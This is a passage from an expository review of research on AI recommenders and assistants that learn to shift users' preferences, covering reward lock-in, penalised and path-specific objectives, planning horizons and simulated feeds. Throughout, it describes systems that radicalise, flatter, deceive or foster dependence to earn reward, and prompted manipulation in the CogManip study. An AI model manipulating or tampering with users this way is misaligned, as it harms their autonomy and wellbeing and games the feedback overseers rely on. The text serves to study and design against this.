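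The penalised objective from the 2022 paper combines three of these by adding the scores based on present, initial and natural preferences. Six of the eight can leave Bob alone, but some fail in other cases.

### Reward lock-in

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Even if he later returns to his natural state by chance, his initial preferences still value showing him more at 100 and leaving him alone at −100, so the system draws him back in although he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

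Their example with a therapy chatbot is closer to real products. The company first trains a reward model on the preferences of a user called Charlie, then trains the chatbot over long simulated conversations to maximise that model's score. Charlie initially endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, so replies that encourage them score well. He might later have questioned them, but the reward model would still score encouragement highly.

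A system can also stop people from having the experiences that would change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that plays a cooking game with someone who likes serving dishes and has no interest in preparing onions. The person would come to like preparing onions after handling one, and would then serve fewer dishes. A robot trained on the person's initial preferences would therefore have an incentive to block their way to the onions. An assistant could similarly steer a user away from a new hobby.

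Relearning the preferences from time to time may not solve the problem. A person the system has kept in the same state will express the same preferences again, and the new reward model will match the old one.

Assistants could slow changes in people's values even without seeking reward. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model a population in which each person has an assistant that remembers their values. Let V be a person's values, M the assistant's record of them, and E the values that best suit the person's circumstances. Leaving out the influence of friends and random variation, their rules are

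Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + α(Mₜ − Vₜ) + w(Eₜ − Vₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + λ(Vₜ − Mₜ).

The assistant pulls the person towards its record with strength α, experience pulls the person towards E with strength w, and the assistant updates its record at rate λ. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the person's values eventually trail behind E by

(v / w)(1 + α / λ).

Without the assistant, the gap would be v / w. If α equals λ, the assistant doubles the gap. If it updates its record a tenth as fast, the gap is eleven times as large as it would be without the assistant. People in the model also use an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if both are out of touch with their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

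They conclude that assistants should adapt. Updating helps more in this model than in Carroll and colleagues' example because experience keeps changing people's values, which gives the assistant something new to learn. But the model assumes both the pull towards old values and the existence of a best set of values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting the surrounding norms can be a moral duty, and falling behind those norms would then be no loss. Faster updating could also restore some of the incentive to change users, as it could in a feed that relies on predicted clicks.

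### The reluctant poet

A system scored by someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

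A life of poetry is the best outcome by Derek's initial preferences, so the assistant encourages him to start and to continue. As a result, he comes to dislike poetry and values each further step at −10. This change doesn't affect the assistant's score, because his new preferences don't count towards it. Carroll and colleagues show that this kind of objective can make someone's later life arbitrarily bad by their own later standards.

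Scoring by natural preferences gives the same result. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet but not become one, so his natural preferences also favour poetry. The assistant therefore diverts him from his natural course to satisfy the preferences he would have had on it. So two of the three terms in the 2022 paper's penalty would favour poetry, and only his present unhappiness would count against it.

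The example can be read less gloomily. People often choose demanding things, such as parenthood or a doctorate, knowing they will sometimes regret them, and they may want help continuing. Derek's case is troubling because the unhappiness never ends and the assistant never takes it into account.

### Forbidding influence, or requiring every self to agree

The constrained objective lets the assistant maximise Derek's satisfaction at each moment, but only with policies under which his cognitive states evolve exactly as they would without the assistant. Encouragement would change him, so the assistant must leave him alone.

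This condition is very strict. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so even telling someone a fact they would not otherwise have learned could violate it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under this condition. The assistant also must not prevent harmful changes that would have happened without it, such as someone becoming addicted to gambling.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to permit some influence. Its first condition is unambiguous desirability (the "UD"). A policy π meets this condition if

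EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction) for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

where EUθ is the expected total value as judged in that state. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor chose, Taylor would later prefer to have chosen it. But every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career. The constrained objective would forbid this because it changes Taylor's preferences.

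Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable, so ParetoUD would often recommend it. They are right that inaction always passes the first condition, but it fails the second whenever a better policy also passes the first, as in Taylor's case. The more serious problem is that any reachable version of a person can veto a policy. If an assistant helped natural Bob to recognise false claims, the conspiracy theorist he could become might judge it worse than inaction, and that alone would rule it out. The more ways a system can change people, the more versions of them can veto its policies.

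ParetoUD also depends on the inaction policy, as do the natural-shifts and constrained objectives. Using any of them for an assistant therefore raises the same problem of deciding what would have happened to the woman with knee pain.

### Ratings that people give afterwards

Carroll and colleagues also suggest that, of the eight objectives, final reward is close to how language models are usually trained on human feedback. On this reading, each token of a reply is a step that may change the annotator's opinion, and the rating reflects the opinion they hold at the end. A model can therefore earn a higher score by winning the annotator over as they read, for example by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

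Influencing Bob gives a higher final reward than doing nothing, even after one step. Showing him a conspiracy theory scores 100 under his changed preferences, while doing nothing scores 10 under his original ones.

This reading depends on some assumptions, including that annotators begin each reply in the same state of mind, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it stretches the idea of a preference change. If we treat each whole reply as a step, instead of each token, the same training looks myopic. Both descriptions lead to much the same prediction, that training can reward a reply for winning over its reader but adds no reward for preparing the reader to approve of later replies.

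Other ways of collecting feedback would change the objective. Training on the sum of a user's ratings across a conversation would be close to real-time reward. Training on a single rating at the end would extend final reward to the whole conversation, so the assistant could get a higher rating by changing the user's mind early on. Training on long simulated conversations, using a reward model learned at the start, would be close to initial reward and would risk lock-in. In practice, reward models usually combine ratings from many people in different states of mind. Carroll and colleagues compare the result to a privileged reward that may not match the preferences of any actual person.

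### Whether caution is worth its cost

Carroll and colleagues describe their 2022 penalty as risk-averse because it prevents some harmless or useful influence in order to make great harm less likely. This trade-off is easiest to justify when a mistake would be hard to discover. Bob the conspiracy theorist and Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about unhealthy food, are both satisfied afterwards, so asking them would not reveal a problem. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues add that designers should be especially careful where they cannot define inaction, and should ask whether to build the system at all if no useful action is clearly better than inaction.

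The opposing argument is that penalising all departures would count an assistant's successes as failures. An assistant may help a student come to enjoy mathematics, or help a patient stop wanting to drink. Carroll and colleagues, too, warned in 2022 against a system that tries to keep preferences static, and in 2024 they described beneficial influence as possibly the main value of educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

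*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that preferences change through learning and reflection as well as through drift. Sometimes a person has only learned a better way to pursue the same ends, and an assistant can treat the informed preference as its target. This doesn't help when someone's informed preferences also change, as they might after having a child or losing their faith. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform people in ways they cannot understand beforehand. An assistant that held people to their current values might keep them from such experiences.

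Both sides would benefit from a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at why people's moral judgements changed. An assistant should follow a change that reflects well-formed preferences, but might ignore one that appears when a person has not considered all the information. As the paper acknowledges, this requires understanding what caused the change, which ratings alone seldom reveal.

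Philosophers have proposed tests that rely on the person's own judgement. Carroll and colleagues discuss one by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own standards. This test fails when the influence also changes those standards, as with conspiracy-theorist Bob, who would approve of his conversion. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes that people should approve of the change both before and after it. This would protect Bob, but it would also rule out nudging Diana to get off the sofa.

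Pettigrew has also argued that a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. This is more flexible than giving every self a veto, but someone has to set the weights. Carroll and colleagues note that a person who reconsidered the weights at each decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

People can tell a conversational assistant how they want to change, which they can seldom tell a feed. A patient who asks for help to drink less has approved of losing the taste for alcohol, and Alice asked her assistant in advance to refuse her later requests for junk food. The DR-MDP cannot directly represent people's wishes about their own future preferences, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a way to do so. A penalty could then exempt changes the user had asked for, but it would still need some protection against an assistant that first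 persuades people to ask.

### Governing how preferences form

Drawing on psychology and economics, Kanwal and Tran argue that people form preferences through action, through the tools they use and even through being asked what they want, rather than starting with finished preferences that a system then disturbs. An assistant that helps someone choose a career therefore helps form that person's preference, and designers should govern that process instead of trying to have no effect on it.

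They also divide preferences into four layers, which are short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and values. On this view, Alice's request for fast food may not mean that she has changed, because she can want fast food and still be committed to her health. A system that recorded only her latest request would mistake a conflict between layers for a change in her preferences.

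Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create lasting conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject the course of events when looking back.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not move too far from a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not increase factual errors that shape what the person wants.
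- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence is the closest to a penalty on preference shifts. The distance at step t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where θₜ here stands for the person's preferences, π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, and d is a measure of distance. The sum of these distances must not exceed a budget B, and no single distance may exceed a limit δ. Unlike a penalty, this allows moderate changes at no cost, so a tutor could change a student within the limits. If π₀ is a good human tutor, even a large change might use up little of the budget.

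Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures only how far the person is from the baseline, so a system could move someone all the way to the limit in one step. The formula also compares only averages. If a policy is equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right, the average position stays in the middle and the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full distribution of possible outcomes would detect this influence.

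The conditions also have to be applied together. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's final preferences, so Bob could satisfy it once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Bounded influence might prevent his conversion, and epistemic integrity would count against the false claims that caused it. But a bound measured against what would happen without intervention would also protect an existing addiction or habit of discrimination. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, and accept that intervention may sometimes be necessary to preserve a person's agency.

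They present the framework as a sketch and have not trained a system with it. Designers would still have to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the limits, and estimate preferences they cannot observe. Kanwal and Tran propose that the requirements grow with a system's influence. An assistant that talks to someone every day for years would then need much stricter checks than one that occasionally books a flight.

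## Removing the incentive instead of penalising the change

A recommender with a penalty on preference shifts can still gain by influencing its users, because it gets more reward when their preferences stay near the baseline. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training objective under which a system gains nothing by moving people's preferences in any direction. The system may still change those preferences, but only as a side effect of something else that earns reward.

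An earlier version of the idea appears in Taylor's (2016) *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalised Chris Olah's suggestion of a program that maximises a reward signal but ignores any effect it has through the code that computes the signal. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt extended this to decisions over many steps and applied it to users' preferences.

### Delicate state and stability

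Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into two parts. Delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs, is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. The rest is ordinary state, such as the bandwidth a video service uses, which a designer can price exactly.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, or designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The law may forbid a system from influencing something, such as the market price of an asset. If the delicate state is the reward code itself, a program that altered the code might also remove the penalty for altering it.

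Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to influence the state is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but withstands fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes people type out a command before deleting their files prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop someone who wants the files gone.

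### Computing reward as if the user had not changed

At each decision, the system considers an action a and assumes that it will follow its current policy π afterwards. It then chooses the action that maximises the expected value of

U(a, π, Z = Z_ā),

where U is the total reward, Z is the delicate state at every later step, and Z_ā is the course that Z would have taken after a default action ā. For a feed, this is the reward the system would get if its choice affected everything except the user's preferences. In the causal diagram, the calculation removes every arrow that leads from the system's choice to those preferences, so there is no longer a path through them to reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective.

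A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a simple example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves after declining one. The user clicks on a cat post 50% of the time and on a first panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who reads one panda post will click on all the others. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring about 0.97. The path-specific objective holds the user's opinion of pandas at its starting value, so each panda post has a 40% chance of a click, the expected total falls to about 0.66, and the system shows cats.

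The designer has to supply the values of Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of doing so:

| Method | Preferences used in the calculation | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those the user would develop under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the user and the system |
| State baseline | Those predicted by an assumed rule for how preferences normally change | Knowledge of how they normally change |
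| Fixed state | Those the user has when the system makes its decision | A record of them, and little change expected |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two useful approximations. With all three, the values must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being considered, or the incentive returns. If the designer uses the preferences that the system's own policy would produce, the objective is again that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

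The frozen preference model that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which rewards a feed for predicted clicks, is a fixed-state version of this objective. Among the remedies for reward tampering, planning by the current reward rule also uses a fixed state, while estimating the rule the user would have provided under a safe policy uses a policy baseline. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) had already recommended such remedies for language models that might manipulate people into giving better feedback. Unlike several of these remedies, the path-specific objective lets a user's interests affect the record of clicks directly, which makes its values harder to estimate.

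### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a program that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the program has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
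| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary program pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and collects 10. With a path-specific objective and a fixed state, the program calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. By that calculation, pushing the person and taking the short way would earn 0, so the program takes the long way and earns 1.

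In this example, a designer could subtract 11 points for barging, which would reduce the ordinary program's total to −1. The path-specific program behaves well without that penalty, so it is useful when nobody knows how to set one.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a clumsy version that takes a random action 10% of the time and so occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. The fixed state for its next decision is then "in the river", so it takes the short way and collects 10. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 points for each barge. They consider this adaptability desirable in many cases, because a system should respond to the world as it is.

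Removing the incentive is less attractive when the delicate state is a person's mind. If an assistant accidentally made a user dependent on it, it would treat that dependence as given in its next decision. It would have no incentive to deepen the dependence, but also none to reverse it, and it could earn reward by catering to the dependence.

### Two ways of leaving people alone

*Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) distinguishes a system that tries not to influence people from one that doesn't try to influence them. A penalty produces the first kind. Suppose a good article would interest someone in gardening, but random slates of recommendations would not have. A penalised recommender has a reason to withhold the article even if the person would enjoy it. A recommender with a path-specific objective neither gains nor loses from the new interest, so it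 shows the article if the topic suits the person's existing tastes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) prefer this kind of indifference because they think people should remain free to change in response to good arguments and evidence.

An assistant that is indifferent to changing the user can still do damage. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys someone else's car in the fire. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire whether or not the car was there. The paper proves that its definition of intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive. By that definition, a path-specific objective removes the intention to change the user, but it does not prevent the assistant from changing the user as a side effect.

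The mathematics of the two approaches is closer than this contrast suggests. The penalised objective of Carroll and colleagues was

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)P + ν₁I + ν₂N,

where P, I and N value the chosen items by the user's present, initial and natural preferences. Setting ν₁ = 0 and ν₂ = 1 leaves only N. The recommender then maximises the value of its items to the person the user would have become with random slates, which is nearly a path-specific objective with a random policy as the baseline. Setting ν₁ = 1 and ν₂ = 0 instead gives nearly a frozen preference model. Both inherit the objections to natural and initial preferences as standards, including the case of the reluctant poet.

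They differ slightly because, in Carroll and colleagues' version, users still choose items according to their present preferences. Suppose someone's natural preferences give a cooking video a value of 0.6 and a political one 0.4. Offered both, they would pick cooking 55% of the time under the logit formula with β = 1, and N would be 0.51. If the recommender shifts their present values to 0.9 and 0.1, they pick cooking 69% of the time and N rises to 0.54, so the recommender gains by exaggerating a taste. A path-specific objective calculates both the choice and its value from the natural preferences, so the total stays at 0.51 and the gain disappears.

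The two baselines also start at different points. Carroll and colleagues' natural preferences start from the user's first contact with the system, so the penalty can register a change that built up over a year. The path-specific baseline is reset to the user's actual state at each decision, so its objective takes all earlier changes as given and removes only the incentive to cause more.

### The test on a simulated feed

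To test the objective on a feed, Farquhar and colleagues adapted a simulation by Krueger and colleagues. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each type of user has an interest in each type of article, which is the probability of a click, and a loyalty, which determines how often those users visit. A click earns a reward of 1 and increases loyalty. Seeing an article increases users' interest in that type of article, whether or not they click.

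A population of small neural networks chose the articles. Each network learned only from immediate clicks, but every 10 steps the training procedure replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection favoured networks that had made their users easier to predict.

Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as ordinary, because they thought a feed could fairly earn loyalty through good service. They changed only the score used to select networks, calculating it as if users' interests had followed a baseline. The fixed-state baseline kept users' initial interests. The policy baseline simulated how interests would have developed if users had been shown random articles, and the state baseline assumed that each user's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

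They ran each version for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three slowed the drift in interests compared with ordinary selection, and the policy baseline did marginally best. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. These drawbacks are much smaller than the penalised recommender's 30% loss of engagement, although the simulations and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

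But users' interests still drifted a long way. Even a random policy caused some drift, because seeing any article increased interest in it. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they kept showing users topics they already liked. Interests were not stable in this simulation, so removing the incentive to change them could only slow the change. The researchers also could not say how much drift would have been acceptable, because they had no account of what users' preferences ought to be.

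The test also included context swapping, a remedy from Krueger and colleagues' original study. It trains several learners at once and moves each to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up clicks now to make its users more predictable, the benefit goes to whichever learner gets those users next. Context swapping had worked well in very simple environments. In one, a program had to predict two random numbers, and a deliberately bad guess about one made the other easier to predict later. Context swapping reduced such guesses to nearly the level found without selection between learners.

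Rotating learners between groups of users did not work well in Krueger and colleagues' simulated feed, and Farquhar and colleagues found out more about why. The rotation slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. But the variety of users eventually made the networks more accurate, which caused more drift. Each learner also returned to the same users after a full rotation, so the rotation weakened the incentive but did not remove it.

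Context swapping has no obvious counterpart in an assistant that serves everyone with one model. If the company trains that model on all its users' ratings, the same model gets any benefit from changing a user's preferences, however often the company reassigns conversations. Swapping could help when a company compares several candidate models and keeps the one with the best ratings. Assigning each user's next conversation to a random candidate would make it harder for a candidate to benefit from changes it had caused earlier, but it wouldn't address influence within a single conversation.

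### One sentence, two effects

In the simulated feed, interests and loyalty were separate numbers, so the researchers could hold one constant while the other changed. Conversations are harder to divide into separate parts like this. If the assistant tells the woman with knee pain that many people with her condition recover through exercise, it answers her question by changing what she believes, and the new belief makes her less inclined to have the operation.

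If the designer treats all her beliefs as delicate, the objective will use the rating she would have given had she learned nothing from the reply. An informative answer could then score better than an empty one only because of its style. The designer could instead treat her knowledge of surgery as ordinary and her leaning towards it as delicate. The calculation would then need the rating of someone who understood the evidence about exercise but was still as keen on the operation as before.

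Armstrong and Gorman give an example of how this kind of division can go wrong. A mobile game earns money by selling weapons, and it can match a new player against a strong opponent who carries a flashy, expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one. To discourage this, the designer tells the matching program to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

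But the match also teaches the player how to use a mace. In the data, everyone who learned about maces also came to value them more, so a model can predict purchases equally well from a player's knowledge or their opinion. If the model uses knowledge, resetting the player's opinion leaves the prediction unchanged, and the program keeps promoting the mace. More data may include a few players who learned about maces without changing their opinion of them, but these could be unusual people, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the program would then base its treatment of everyone on them.

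The same could happen with medical advice. Most people who learn that exercise works as well as surgery will become less keen on surgery. Those who stay just as keen may have special reasons, such as a job that demands a quick recovery, so their ratings would be a poor guide to anyone else's.

Machine learning has methods for dividing the representation of a text, but they serve a different purpose. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the factors that cause people's ratings from features that merely accompany them. This could help with a spurious cue, such as the goodbyes in Meta's experiment. But a reply that wins a user over does cause a better rating, so this division would probably keep the influence that a path-specific objective is meant to exclude.

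A narrow definition of delicate state might also redirect influence towards the states it leaves out. *CogManip* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with prompts telling it to pursue goals such as steering a user towards an option or increasing the user's dependence. The paper suggests that such goals may shift a model from openly manipulating beliefs towards more covert emotional control. The goals came from a prompt, so the result does not show what training would do. But an assistant whose objective ignored changes in belief could still gain by changing a user's mood, unless the designer had also included moods in the delicate state.

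Dividing state into delicate and ordinary is most practical when the result of a task lies outside the user's mind. Designers can reward a coding assistant for code that passes its tests, and a booking assistant for a valid ticket, without counting the user's opinion of either. The designer of a tutoring assistant would have to treat the student's knowledge as ordinary state, and perhaps their interest in the subject as delicate. Some teachers would object that creating that interest is part of their job.

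### Replies from a user who has not changed

Even with a satisfactory division, training the assistant would require knowing what a hypothetical version of the user, whose preferences had followed the default course, would write next and how they would rate the result. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone cannot identify such effects over more than one step.

The difficulty arises when an event affects reward by both a permitted and a forbidden route. Suppose the assistant asks the woman why she is considering surgery, and she writes a long message listing her reasons. The message helps the assistant give better advice, which is a permitted route to a higher rating. Writing it may also strengthen her wish for surgery, which is a forbidden route. To count only the permitted route, the calculation must combine the conversation that follows her message with the preferences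 she would have developed if she had written something else. Randomly assigning replies to people can show what happens after either message, but it can't show this combination, because nobody can write one message and be affected by writing the other.

In a simulation, a programmer can set the message and the preferences separately. A developer can therefore compute the objective for simulated users, given further assumptions about how they work, but its quality depends on how closely they resemble real users. The fixed-state version is the easiest to build. A developer would estimate someone's preferences at the start of a conversation, then have a simulated user answer and rate every reply using those same preferences. A language model in this role would have to follow and remember an argument without being persuaded by it, which is unusual behaviour to simulate. Whether current models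 can do this reliably is an open question.

Freezing the reward model is not enough to remove the incentive. Replies written during training cannot alter a frozen model, but it learned from people who had already read the replies they were rating. Collecting data on posts shown individually, which Everitt and colleagues suggested for feeds, does not help here because even a single reply can change its reader before they rate it.

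One partial remedy would be to ask people what they want from an answer before they read it, then have another model judge the reply by that standard, which the reply could no longer change. But people often don't know what they want until they see it, and they would tire of being asked. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends collecting preference data through targeted interventions as well as observation, partly because users' different objectives can confound the data. A useful intervention here would record what someone wants, give them one of several replies at random, and then ask them again.

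### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive protects people only if their preferences and beliefs are stable. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and already face influences in many directions, but they present no measurements. Stability is a matter of degree and hard to prove, although one example is enough to show that a state is unstable.

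The hypothesis is easier to accept for political beliefs than for everything an assistant might affect. Political parties compete in public, and their arguments partly cancel out. Someone who discusses their marriage with the same assistant every evening may hear no opposing view. Most of the chatbots in the persuasion experiments had instructions to persuade, so those results mainly concern manipulability. Testing stability would require an assistant with no such goal and a comparison group that did not use it.

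An assistant might also manipulate people without any incentive. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating their training text, which includes novels full of manipulation. Such examples are often too subtle to filter out. A path-specific objective doesn't reward this behaviour for influencing preferences, but it doesn't penalise the behaviour either.

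The most serious cases arise when the reply that best suits a person's existing preferences also changes those preferences for the worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a feed in which the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. An assistant's flattery may work the same way. The gambler in Williams and colleagues' experiment already wanted encouragement, so encouraging replies would score highly even with the gambler's preferences frozen. If those replies also deepened the addiction, the objective would not account for it.

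This makes a path-specific objective better suited to user tampering than to the feedback gaming that researchers have mostly found in assistants. It removes the reward for creating a taste for flattery but not the reward for satisfying an existing one. Ward and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for feeds, where the objective does not prevent echo chambers. They suggest combining it with other methods, but adding a penalty on preference change would again give the system a reason to keep people's preferences from changing.

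## Shortening the planning horizon

The simplest remedy for user tampering is to stop recommenders planning ahead. The designer sets the discount factor γ to 0 so that only the immediate reward counts, and the recommender then gains nothing from a change in preferences that would increase only later rewards. Unlike a penalty, this method requires no baseline or estimate of each person's preferences, and unlike a path-specific objective, it requires no division between delicate and ordinary state.

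Shortening the planning horizon was only partly effective in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items they chose were worth 1.99 with the myopic recommender and −0.08 with the long-horizon one. Judged by users' preferences at the time, the items were worth more, by 3.72 with the myopic recommender and 7.57 with the long-horizon one. The myopic recommender's gap was about half as large, but it still indicates a large shift in preferences. The remaining shift was probably a side effect, because the simulated users tended to adopt whatever tastes the feed was already satisfying. The myopic recommender also produced about 24% less engagement than the long-horizon one.

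### What a longer horizon changes

Some researchers have recommended a short planning horizon as protection against harmful influence. Others have given examples of such influence at a horizon of one step, and a YouTube researcher has suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon. It determines which kinds of influence a system can discover in training, whether they gain the system more reward than they lose it, and whether the reward reflects their long-run harm.

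Discovery is the simplest case. If it takes five conversations to talk someone out of a friendship, a system trained on one conversation at a time never carries out the whole strategy, so training cannot reinforce it.

Even when a system can discover how to influence a user, doing so may not maximise its reward over a short planning horizon. Over two steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist yields a total reward of 0, while leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so influencing him becomes the better policy.

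Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible cognitive states. The theorem assumes that:

- the number of possible situations is finite, and actions have certain results;
- the person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach;
- the person can never change back;
- after the change, some policy earns a higher average reward per step than any policy could earn without it, with each step judged by the person's preferences at the time.

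Under these conditions, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough, because the change loses a limited number of points but brings a gain at every later step. If it loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step, the gains make up for the loss after about 1,000 steps.

The condition that people never change back is strong. Even Bob doesn't meet it, because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing, although influencing him still benefits the system. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a conversation had disappeared within months. A system would have to keep renewing such an effect, and doing so might cancel the gain. The theorem also describes the best possible policies, which a given training run may not find.

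A longer horizon can also make influence less attractive, as Carroll and colleagues show with clickbait. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a trusting user gives clickbait a score of 4 and ordinary news a 3, but that clickbait leaves the user disillusioned, so that everything afterwards scores 1. A myopic recommender shows clickbait. Over two steps, showing clickbait first yields at most 4 + 1 = 5, while showing news twice yields 3 + 3 = 6, so a recommender with a horizon of two shows news first. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test of the idea succeeded.

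Lengthening the planning horizon to get rid of clickbait could encourage a different kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a company that does this, and its recommender learns to make people addicted as a result. They say it is an open question whether real recommenders learn such strategies.

Influence also doesn't always become steadily more or less attractive as the planning horizon lengthens. In one of their constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the points per step eventually falling below zero.

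| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15, so a designer who shortened the horizon from 20 to 10 as a precaution would create an incentive to influence. To choose a safe horizon, the designer would need to know how long each kind of influence takes to work and how long its benefits last, which is much of the knowledge that a short horizon was supposed to make unnecessary.

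### Systems that are less myopic than they look

A recommender can score one item at a time and still plan ahead if the score covers a long period. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos by their predicted effect on watch time over a whole session. Suppose a company trains a model to predict this from sessions run by its old recommender. The company then shows the videos with the highest predictions, collects new sessions and retrains the model on them. Each round measures how well the current policy does over a session and improves that policy, which are the two steps of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated rounds lead to the same policy as full reinforcement learning.

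In practice, predictions are imperfect, users change for other reasons, and companies filter and reorder the results. But the effective horizon may be as long as the period the metric covers. Meta's engineers have suggested using whether users return the next day as a signal. Repeated training on that signal could give an assistant a horizon of at least a day, even if the algorithm treats every reply separately.

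Krueger and colleagues found another way for long-run incentives to return. They built a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A program trained only on immediate reward (γ = 0) should therefore defect, and such programs almost always did when trained alone. Krueger and colleagues then trained populations of these programs with the selection procedure from their simulated news feed, which replaces the worst programs with copies of the best. Many populations learned to cooperate, although each program still trained only on its immediate reward. Programs that had cooperated were in a better position when the procedure compared them,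 so it copied them. Cooperation emerged more often in larger populations and with more frequent replacement.

The same outer process made the simulated news feed more accurate, but users' interests also drifted sooner and further. The additional drift appeared only once recommenders were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, selection was associated with less drift, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

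A myopic program that used Q-learning with γ = 0 failed even without an outer process. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, its record contained mostly the outcomes of repeated cooperation, worth 0, and repeated defection, worth −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was at any single step. Setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, so a developer has to test for it.

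Choosing between versions of an assistant could be an outer process of the same kind. Suppose a company trains ten versions on single replies, gives each to a random group of users for two months, and keeps the version whose users return most often. If one version happens to make people dependent on it, its retention rises and the company selects it. If the next ten versions start from that one, dependence can increase with each round. An A/B test that lasts a few days and counts thumbs-up ratings would favour such versions less, because it ends before slow changes in users can affect the result.

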